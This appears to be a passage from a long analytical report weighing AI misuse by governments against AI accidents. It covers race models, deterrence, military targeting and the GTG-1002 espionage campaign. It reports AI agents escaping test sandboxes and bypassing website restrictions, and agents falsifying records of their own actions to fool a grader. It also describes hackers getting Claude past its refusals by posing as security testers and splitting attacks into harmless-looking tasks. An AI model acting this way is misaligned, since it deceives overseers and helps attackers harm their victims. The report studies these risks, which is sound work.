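The obvious objection is that these incidents did very little damage. Stolen credentials and a harassed software maintainer do not compare with what China's government has done in Xinjiang, and anyone who ranks dangers by the harm so far should put governments first. People who fear accidents reply that the agents at Hugging Face did limited harm because their goal was only to get a pass mark. That is a fair point about the incident, but the argument then depends on a forecast about what goals later systems will pursue.

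The accidents also happened mainly in tests with safeguards off. This objection is strong, given the hundredfold difference, but it doesn't cover every case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The company's tests before deployment had missed them, and it paused access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI saw no serious circumvention for several weeks after it added controls and restored limited access. TechSpot describes an OpenAI agent that in June bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September, but it found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

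OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September. It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said its unauthorised behaviour "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A government that wants AI for hacking will presumably want the hacking safeguards removed, which makes its misuse a likely setting for accidents.

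In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security professionals raise a more basic doubt. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the US cybersecurity agency, says companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour, though with some loss of speed. Ciaran Martin, who once led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Martin says it isn't credible because Amodei doesn't explain how the swarm would survive or evade the police.

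Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, has claimed that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answers that the best models need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. Tait's argument is stronger for now. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to copy their model. It ran on computers OpenAI had provided, and OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment if it had known about the attack.

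The accidents partly support the experts, because ordinary precautions were missing or broken each time. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors, AISI had left the internet open, and the automatic shutdown failed in September. Anthropic admits that its tests relied largely on one layer of defence. Yet these organisations are among the richest and best informed in the field, and OpenAI's September escape came two months after a very public warning. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from isolated computers that the company had tested, through flaws that nobody had known about. Hartman is probably right that companies could control today's agents, but it is much less clear that every developer will do so every time, especially as the models improve.

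None of the 2026 accidents came close to being irreparable. People could still stop the agents, so none was a full loss of control, and the claim that nobody could repair the worst accident remains a prediction. The most relevant evidence for that prediction is a less publicised METR finding that agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, because they expected the scoring software to read those records. They succeeded in places in roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a grader, but people rely on the same records to decide when to stop a run.

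## The case that the comparison is badly framed

Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that ranking misuse against accidents puts the focus in the wrong place. People who do it usually start with the last in a series of causes, such as the ruler who gave an order or the agent that broke out of its test computer. Those worried about misuse want to change a bad person's motives or deny them the technology, and those worried about accidents want a more careful engineer. Both assume that one person's better behaviour would have prevented the harm, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations it would hardly have changed the danger. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

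They want analysts to ask how AI changes the incentives people face, and how the incentives people already face change the AI they build.

### Timetables and brakes

The railways of 1914 illustrate how a technology changes incentives. According to a disputed account, their timetables left ministers with a choice between full mobilisation and none. If that account is right, a calmer minister or a better railway engineer would have faced the same choice.

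Zwetsloot and Dafoe see a similar danger in hacking. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each state has a stronger reason to break into its rivals' networks before a crisis, and to escalate quickly once one starts. Those break-ins would be misuse, but the incentive for them would remain even if a state replaced its spy chief with a less aggressive one.

Their example of incentives changing AI is Uber's 2018 crash. They say engineers had disabled the emergency brake to avoid looking worse than competitors. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, complicates this account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), published nine months after their essay. According to the report, the car's maker, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.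 Both companies gave a technical reason: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. In Volvo's simulations, its braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's path.

The commentators who first blamed the car's vision were partly right, because Uber's software had its own faults. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it did nothing for a second, as designed, and then planned only a gentle slowdown.

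This makes the crash a less clear example of competitive pressure. But Uber made Volvo's braking available alongside its own software after the crash, so the technical obstacle could be overcome.

The investigation supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe better in another way. The NTSB named the human operator, the last link, as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road but spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight only as contributing factors, yet it addressed all six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities.

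A legislature or a court can change the incentives for every company in a country at once, but no authority can do that for states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents but thought the United States would adopt them if its adversaries gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

### What the word "accident" hides

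In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI researcher David Krueger says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and thinks that calling the result an accident would absolve them, when "they should have known better". Krueger also rejects the term "misuse" and argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

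Rohin Shah, citing Boeing, replied that people do blame companies for accidents. He thinks "structural" is the word that lets people escape blame, since it suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that "accident" suggests the solution is for developers to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accidents and misuse because newcomers need to know whether the people who switched on a deadly AI wanted it to kill anyone. He finds that many keep assuming they did, even after repeated corrections. Byrnes also pointed out that people can be at fault for an accident, since President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame.

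Shah and Byrnes have the stronger argument about the word. But Byrnes agreed with Krueger that the two categories don't cover everything. Suppose two countries fight a war, each side's AI does what its generals ask, and the crossfire kills everyone. Byrnes would call that neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger added that his main objection was to treating the two words as the only choices.

A finer scale would deal with much of the complaint about negligence. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) borrowed one from law: intent, a known side effect, a known chance of a side effect (recklessness), a chance that someone should have known about (negligence), and harm that nobody could have expected. If misuse includes harm that people knowingly accept, it covers the first two and most recklessness. Negligence still counts as an accident,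 but the scale separates it from harm that nobody could have expected.

Clarke and Whittlestone also give a reason to doubt Krueger's "large majority". They treat structure as a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash involved incompetence as well as bad incentives, so it makes no sense to ask what share of all risk is structural. They suggest asking how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other remedies. Krueger may be right that changing incentives would often reduce the risk most, but the post gives no evidence that would settle this.

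### Harms that make each other worse

Even people who can classify every harm correctly may be unable to say which kind did more damage. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a future in which AI causes several separate harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Together they cause a catastrophe, doing much more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone.

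Society's ability to cope links these threats. At its peak, Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity, and frequent AI disasters could tie up governments in the same way. Disinformation could stop people agreeing on what has gone wrong. Rising inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state, while the rich, with private hospitals and gated communities, have little reason to fix these problems.

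Suppose a government's disinformation campaign would do 10 units of harm alone, a failure in the power grid's AI would also do 10, and the two together would do 50 because nobody would believe the emergency broadcasts. The extra 30 units can't be attributed to either cause alone. Preventing either one would avoid 40 units of harm, so adding the two contributions would give 80 units, more than the 50 that the two caused together.

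Bales thinks the same process could help a misaligned AI take over. If a few people already hold power, the AI systems working for them start with a great deal of it, and a weakened society is less likely to notice the danger or agree on a response. The ruler's misuse of AI would then have made the accident more likely.

Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out most of the good that AI might do, such as strengthening cyber defences. He also admits that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. His model gives good reason to distrust simple totals of harm, but it doesn't estimate how often harms make each other worse.

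### A race between two countries

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show with simple mathematics how rivalry can produce a disaster that nobody wants. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. The teams can be companies or countries, and three quantities matter:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Caution runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). It is also the chance that the team's AI works safely if it wins, so caution of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.
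- Enmity is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams.

Suppose that country A leads country B by 0.4 in capability, both know it, and enmity is 1, so each country places no value on the other's victory. If A takes every precaution, B can draw level by reducing its own caution from 1 to 0.6. B takes the risk because it would still have a 60% chance of avoiding disaster if it won. A then has to cut its caution to stay ahead, and B cuts again. The process stops when A's caution reaches 0.4, because B could then catch up only by dropping to zero, which guarantees disaster. A therefore wins the race,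 but with a 60% chance of disaster.

In general, if A's caution is *s*, its lead is *d* and enmity is *e*, B can catch up by choosing caution of *s* − *d*. Letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to B. B stops competing when *s* − *d* is no larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which happens once *s* falls to *d*/*e*. A's caution is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Enmity | A's lead | A's caution | B's caution if it draws level | Chance of disaster |
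|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |

With enmity at 0.5, narrowing the lead from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts both countries' caution to a quarter of its previous level, even though neither country has become more wicked or less competent.

The disaster in this model is always an accident, but the enmity between competitors can include fear of misuse. A country that expects the winner to blackmail or conquer it will consider losing almost as bad as a disaster. Fear that another government will misuse AI can therefore make accidents more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

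The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67% if both teams know both.

That result may depend on the teams choosing their caution only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. When the hazard is moderate, both racing and holding back can be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises similar work by Fudenberg and Koh, who find that high risk rules out endless racing and that hidden capabilities make restraint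 harder to sustain. The second finding is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, probably because rivals who meet repeatedly can reward restraint, but only if they can see it.

Other models reach different conclusions about whether shared danger deters anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it may not, because a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out when each side compares its options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. All these results depend heavily on their assumptions, and nobody has measured the enmity between real governments on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2013 model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, though the model explains well how a close race could make careful people neglect safety.

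### Whether the ranking still matters

Rivalry doesn't cause all of either danger, so people can't just work on rivalry and ignore which danger is greater. China's government uses surveillance in Xinjiang to control its own population, which doesn't require a foreign rival. The UK's AI Security Institute wasn't racing to sell a model when it left internet access enabled during its tests.

The categories also help people who can't do anything about rivalry. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, group risks by the remedies they need. A company can keep a malicious user away from dangerous abilities, and it can monitor a model it doesn't trust, but those are different tasks. The paper excludes structural risks, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create.

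Some remedies help regardless of which danger is greater. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements", such as compulsory risk assessments by outsiders with full access to a model before deployment. The assessors might find that an agent tends to break into systems outside its task, or that someone trained it to obey one official above the law. Looking for one fault doesn't make the other worse. But assessments take time, so a country in a close race will be tempted to skip them, and they can't restrain a government that keeps the assessors out.

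Merging rival projects is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues recommend it because fewer teams usually means less danger. In their model, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 80% to 50% when enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability. But a merger inside one country could also give its leader exclusive control of the best AI, which is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

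Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between aligning AI and preventing its misuse. The same trade-off arises over making AI easy to correct, which safety researchers call corrigibility. If a corrigible system began attacking the wrong targets, an army could fix it, but the same property would let a president planning a coup give it new targets. Whether to make a system corrigible therefore depends partly on which of these cases its designers think is more likely, and how bad each would be.

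## What governments gain from AI: military advantage and sabotage

How likely a government is to misuse AI depends partly on what it expects to gain. Officials talk openly about making decisions faster than the enemy, doing more with the same staff and keeping up with rivals. They say much less about hurting an opponent without being blamed, although one US Army programme seems well suited to doing that.

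### Speed of decision

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that the US military used to choose and attack targets in Iran. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted communications on one map and marks possible targets. It then suggests a weapon, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved this information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

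The war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The count comes from the government that did the bombing, and it doesn't measure whether the strikes succeeded. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

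Faster targeting also leaves less time for checking. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and US intelligence had missed the change, although the school had been fenced off by 2016. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Maven produced targets faster than people could verify them. Officials quoted by The New York Times blamed human error, not new technology. Both explanations can be true, because outdated intelligence can mislead people at any pace, but they have more chances to notice the error when they work slowly. If nobody knew that the building was a school, the strike was an accident, even though the campaign was deliberate.

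Other armies want the same advantage. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Israel's armed forces, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI system produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at China's Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system built on the Chinese model DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Kochavi was describing a system he had seen used in war, but the Chinese figure is a laboratory claim, so it is better evidence of what China's military researchers want than of what its army can do.

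### Scale without recruits

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison, which CSIS quotes from an earlier assessment, somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because an exercise is easier than a war. But the reported reduction in staff is about a hundredfold, so it would still be large even if the comparison greatly overstated it.

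Army Cyber Command defends the US Army's networks and hacks its enemies. It has a unit of about 10 people who build AI agents and train each one for a job that a human does now, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. The unit has "mapped out" an entire network defence team made of agents, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports.

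This work is defensive, but the smaller staff matters for the argument about coups, because 20 people will include far fewer who might refuse an order than 2,000 would. So far, though, the Pentagon has mostly given the tools to its existing staff. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026.

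### Lower cost

Drones are the clearest example of how AI can reduce the number of weapons needed to hit a target. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so both Ukraine and Russia want drones that can finish an attack alone. In a 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous weapons, Kateryna Bondar estimated that AI guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

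The main public evidence of Russia's military use of AI comes from Ukraine, its enemy. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, which it said used AI to find and select targets, using a computer module from the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian engineers could take captured drones apart, so they are a good source on the parts but a weaker one on how well the drone selects targets.

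Governments hope AI will let each military hacker do more. US Cyber Command, which is responsible for hacking across the US military, requested $5 million for its first dedicated AI programme in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that part of the money would go towards automating target selection and mission planning, so that the command could run more operations and prepare each one faster.

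The percentage makes the change look bigger than it is. The command had moved the original $5 million from another of its budgets, according to MeriTalk, and it expects the annual request to fall to $47 million by fiscal 2030. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon also wants $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system, about 17 times as much. Public budgets can't show what intelligence agencies spend in secret, or whether the money buys much. A Cyber Command official told Matishak (2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*) that everyone there was doing their own "home brew" version of AI.

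### Deniability and the ECHOTRIBBLE project

Army Cyber Command also wants agents that attack. Biddle (2026) obtained documents about a project codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE and describes it in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. The project is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Its agents would move through an enemy's network, find a target and "neutralize" it, which could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it.

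In an example from the Army's public slides, the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices on the network and makes copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. According to a public web page quoted in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026), the software "must operate with minimal human oversight" and must work on air-gapped systems, meaning computers with no connection to outside networks.

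Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), a summary of Biddle's report, says the agents would report back as little as possible, hide any messages they had to send and destroy themselves afterwards. These features would make an attack easier to deny, because investigators often identify hackers by tracing the servers their malware contacts, and an agent that makes its own decisions needs less contact. The documents present these features as stealth, though, which an army has good reasons to want even in a war it admits to fighting.

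ECHOTRIBBLE remains a plan. The Army received 65 proposals and chose one on 8 October 2026, without naming the company. The Army's slides scheduled delivery of a prototype for around 23 November, after about six months' work, but there was still no contract in October, so that date was probably too optimistic.

Commercial models could also make attacks harder to attribute. General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's AI chief, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* that the command's systems should be able to run even a Chinese model if operators wanted one. He wanted flexibility, but an American attack that used a Chinese model might also mislead investigators. After the accidents of 2026, a government whose AI agent damaged a foreign power grid could claim that the agent had acted without orders. Outsiders would struggle to disprove this without the agent's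 instructions and records.

### Fear that a rival will move first

American officials almost always mention China when they ask for money for military AI. Cyber Command warns in its budget documents that China is investing heavily in AI and putting American infrastructure at risk. Sutton (2026), a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, told Congress in April that this is a "decisive era" for countries that adopt AI early.

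China's 2019 defence white paper makes nearly the same argument about the United States. It accuses the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, warns that China could suffer a technological surprise, and predicts that war will become "intelligent". Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. These are public statements, and officials who want bigger budgets have a reason to exaggerate threats. But as the race model shows, fear can make a government act even when it is inaccurate.

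There is also evidence of Chinese spending. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy estimated that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, based on 343 AI equipment contracts that it awarded in 2020. The military itself published the procurement notices they used, so the study is better evidence than a rival's accusation, but it leaves out secret purchases and is now old.

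### Commercial models in war

A government can get many of these benefits by buying a model that companies also use. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during the Iran campaign. According to Washington Post reporting summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One describes Claude itself as an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together and did not recommend targets. The Post's list covers the whole system, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven runs on classified networks, so outsiders can't measure how much Claude added. Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target.

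The evidence about Venezuela is weaker. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that US forces used Claude through Palantir in the January 2026 raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026), and Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on any specific operation. Later accounts mention planning but don't explain what Claude did, which could have ranged from summarising documents to choosing a route.

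The Pentagon later began replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said under oath that Maven was already using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, and that Maven had helped US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that the government submitted the statement to defend the power supply of an xAI data centre against a lawsuit. Stanley was in a position to know, but he had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

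Other governments also use commercial models. The Associated Press reviewed internal company data in 2025 and found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen almost 200-fold within six months of the Hamas attack of October 2023. Iran may have tried to use Claude. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to target US naval forces with it, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

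### What Stuxnet cost and what it achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm that copied itself from machine to machine, is still the best-known act of sabotage by software. It targeted the Iranian plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas to enrich it. The United States and Israel have never officially admitted responsibility, but David Sanger of The New York Times attributed Stuxnet to them in 2012 after interviewing officials involved.

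The control computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the Stuxnet worm in, probably on a USB stick. It spread through Windows computers using four flaws that Microsoft did not know about. It did nothing harmful until it found industrial controllers arranged like those at Natanz. Then it changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings it had recorded earlier.

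Estimates of the cost differ enormously. The security company Symantec thought a core team of five to ten people could have written the code in about six months. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2024 that Michael Hayden, who led the CIA at the time, put the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion. Much of the gap could come from work that Symantec didn't count, such as spying on the plant, getting the worm inside and testing it on real centrifuges. Ralph Langner, an engineer who analyzed the code, estimated well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

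The Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Officials told Sanger that the operation delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), used international inspectors' figures to argue that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew in this period. The attackers gained at most a delay, without an air raid or any deaths.

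AI would make some of this work much cheaper. Models can look for unknown flaws, write attack code, adapt it to different devices and sort through stolen engineering documents. They can't easily provide a spy who has access to the building, or real centrifuges for a test. AI may therefore help least with the more expensive parts of an operation like Stuxnet.

An AI agent might also need less preparation. Stuxnet's developers had to decide everything in advance because they couldn't easily steer the worm once it was inside. An agent could study an unfamiliar plant after arriving and work out what to break. But the strongest models need a data centre, so an agent cut off from the internet would have to run a weaker model on the plant's own computers.

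Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 also combined cheap technology with lengthy human work. Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in trucks and launched them close to the bases. Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Either figure is a lot of damage for small drones, but Ukraine needed about 18 months to plan the operation and smuggle the drones into Russia.

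### Sabotaging a rival's AI

AI projects could themselves become targets of sabotage, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to fear any rival that comes close to building an AI far more capable than people. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of it, and everyone might suffer. Other states would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they feared misuse or an accident.

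"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state worried about a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Each state knows that its rivals can do this, so none makes an all-out attempt to get ahead. The paper argues that states are already in this situation, and that it would be more stable if governments stated clearly what they would do and data centres were built away from cities.

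*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research institute RAND, discusses a serious weakness in the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires it to strike before anything terrible has happened, based on what it thinks a rival is about to achieve.

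That makes detection crucial. Satellite photos can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are running a customer service chatbot or training a dangerous new model. A better training method may leave no visible sign. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest acting when a project tries to let AI improve itself with little human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this trigger is too vague and may come too late. An earlier trigger would be safer if the danger is real, but it would cause more attacks on harmless projects.

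Sabotage risks escalation because the hidden attacks that states are most willing to use are also the least decisive. Engineers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy, just as Iran replaced its centrifuges. If hidden attacks only cause delays, a frightened government has to choose between giving up and bombing a building in a country that may have nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation makes a threat to bomb hard to believe, and very dangerous if the government means it.

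A state can also hide its project by splitting the work between several sites, burying them or keeping copies of the model elsewhere. Supporters of MAIM can reply that frontier training needs so much electricity and so many chips and people that it would be hard to hide completely, and that an attacker doesn't need certainty to discourage a rival. That is plausible while training depends on a few enormous sites. But if deterrence works only until a rival learns to hide, every state has a reason to move its most dangerous work out of sight, where outsiders are also less able to notice an accident.

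### Why governments hold back

Governments have had good reasons to use sabotage less than they could, including fear of retaliation. A 2013 document from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service, described Iranian attacks on American banks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The Intercept published the document two years later.

Using a secret tool can also expose it. Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers, and security companies then published how it worked. In 2017 an unknown group published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and within weeks North Korean hackers had used one in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. An agency that spent a year finding a flaw will therefore use it carefully. AI could weaken this restraint by finding another flaw within a week, so that the agency has less to lose if the first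 is exposed.

A government that has broken into a rival's network often gains more by staying unnoticed than by doing damage. It can read a power company's files for years and still be able to shut down the company's network in a war. If it attacks sooner, the victim will look for the intruder and probably remove it, which would end that access. This restraint is strongest in peacetime and largely disappears once war begins.

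Unreliable systems worry the military as well. Hyrum Anderson, a security executive who used to work for the US government, asked Biddle whether an ECHOTRIBBLE agent on its way to a target might disable an American water utility because an enemy had hidden equipment there. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, an Army official was concerned that enemies could attack the agents themselves. General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, says in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that humans still take responsibility for every risk.

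Novotny likewise told Axios that Cyber Command would never release a tool without a human involved, and that it would know in advance where a country's hospitals and schools were. The second assurance is hard to accept after the strike on Minab, because American intelligence had been wrong about a school for about a decade. The first may not hold in wartime. After an exercise based on a conflict in the Pacific, the Army began considering a policy that would give agents more freedom during a war, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Commanders would then be relying more heavily on agents at the time when they were least able to check what the agents were doing.

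## How far AI has helped governments hack

ECHOTRIBBLE and similar plans show what armies hope AI will do. Most public evidence of how AI has already helped government hackers comes from the American companies whose models they used. Those companies have reported a good deal of spying by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but almost none by the United States or its allies.

Breaking into a network usually takes five stages, though hackers often go back and repeat some of them:

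- **Scouting** means finding out what computers the target has and who uses them.
- **Preparing** means finding a flaw to exploit, or making the malware and fake emails for the attack.
- **Breaking in** means getting control of a first machine or account.
- **Spreading** means collecting passwords and moving on to other machines.
- **Taking** means finding the valuable files, copying them out and sorting them. A saboteur would do damage at this point instead.

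AI saves a hacker time if it helps only with scouting and preparation, but it can do the work of much of a hacking team if it can also break into a network, spread through it and steal data.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a government apparently using AI in all five stages. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins.

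Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

A person started each attack by naming a target, and Claude then did the scouting almost unaided, often on several targets at once. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack and get into the network, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database of user accounts, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. People also approved using stolen passwords to spread to other systems.

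Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. If people did the rest, they got five to ten times as much done per hour as they would have without Claude. That is probably an overestimate, because it assumes that people would otherwise have done everything Claude did, including any scanning that a skilled hacker would have skipped. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

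The percentage describes how people and Claude split the work. It doesn't show that the group broke into any network it couldn't have broken into without AI. The hackers relied mostly on standard security tools that anyone can download, and their own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. The campaign was still misuse, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

Other security researchers were sceptical and complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suspected a campaign to frighten politicians into regulating open models out of existence. A day after its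 announcement, Anthropic also corrected its claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

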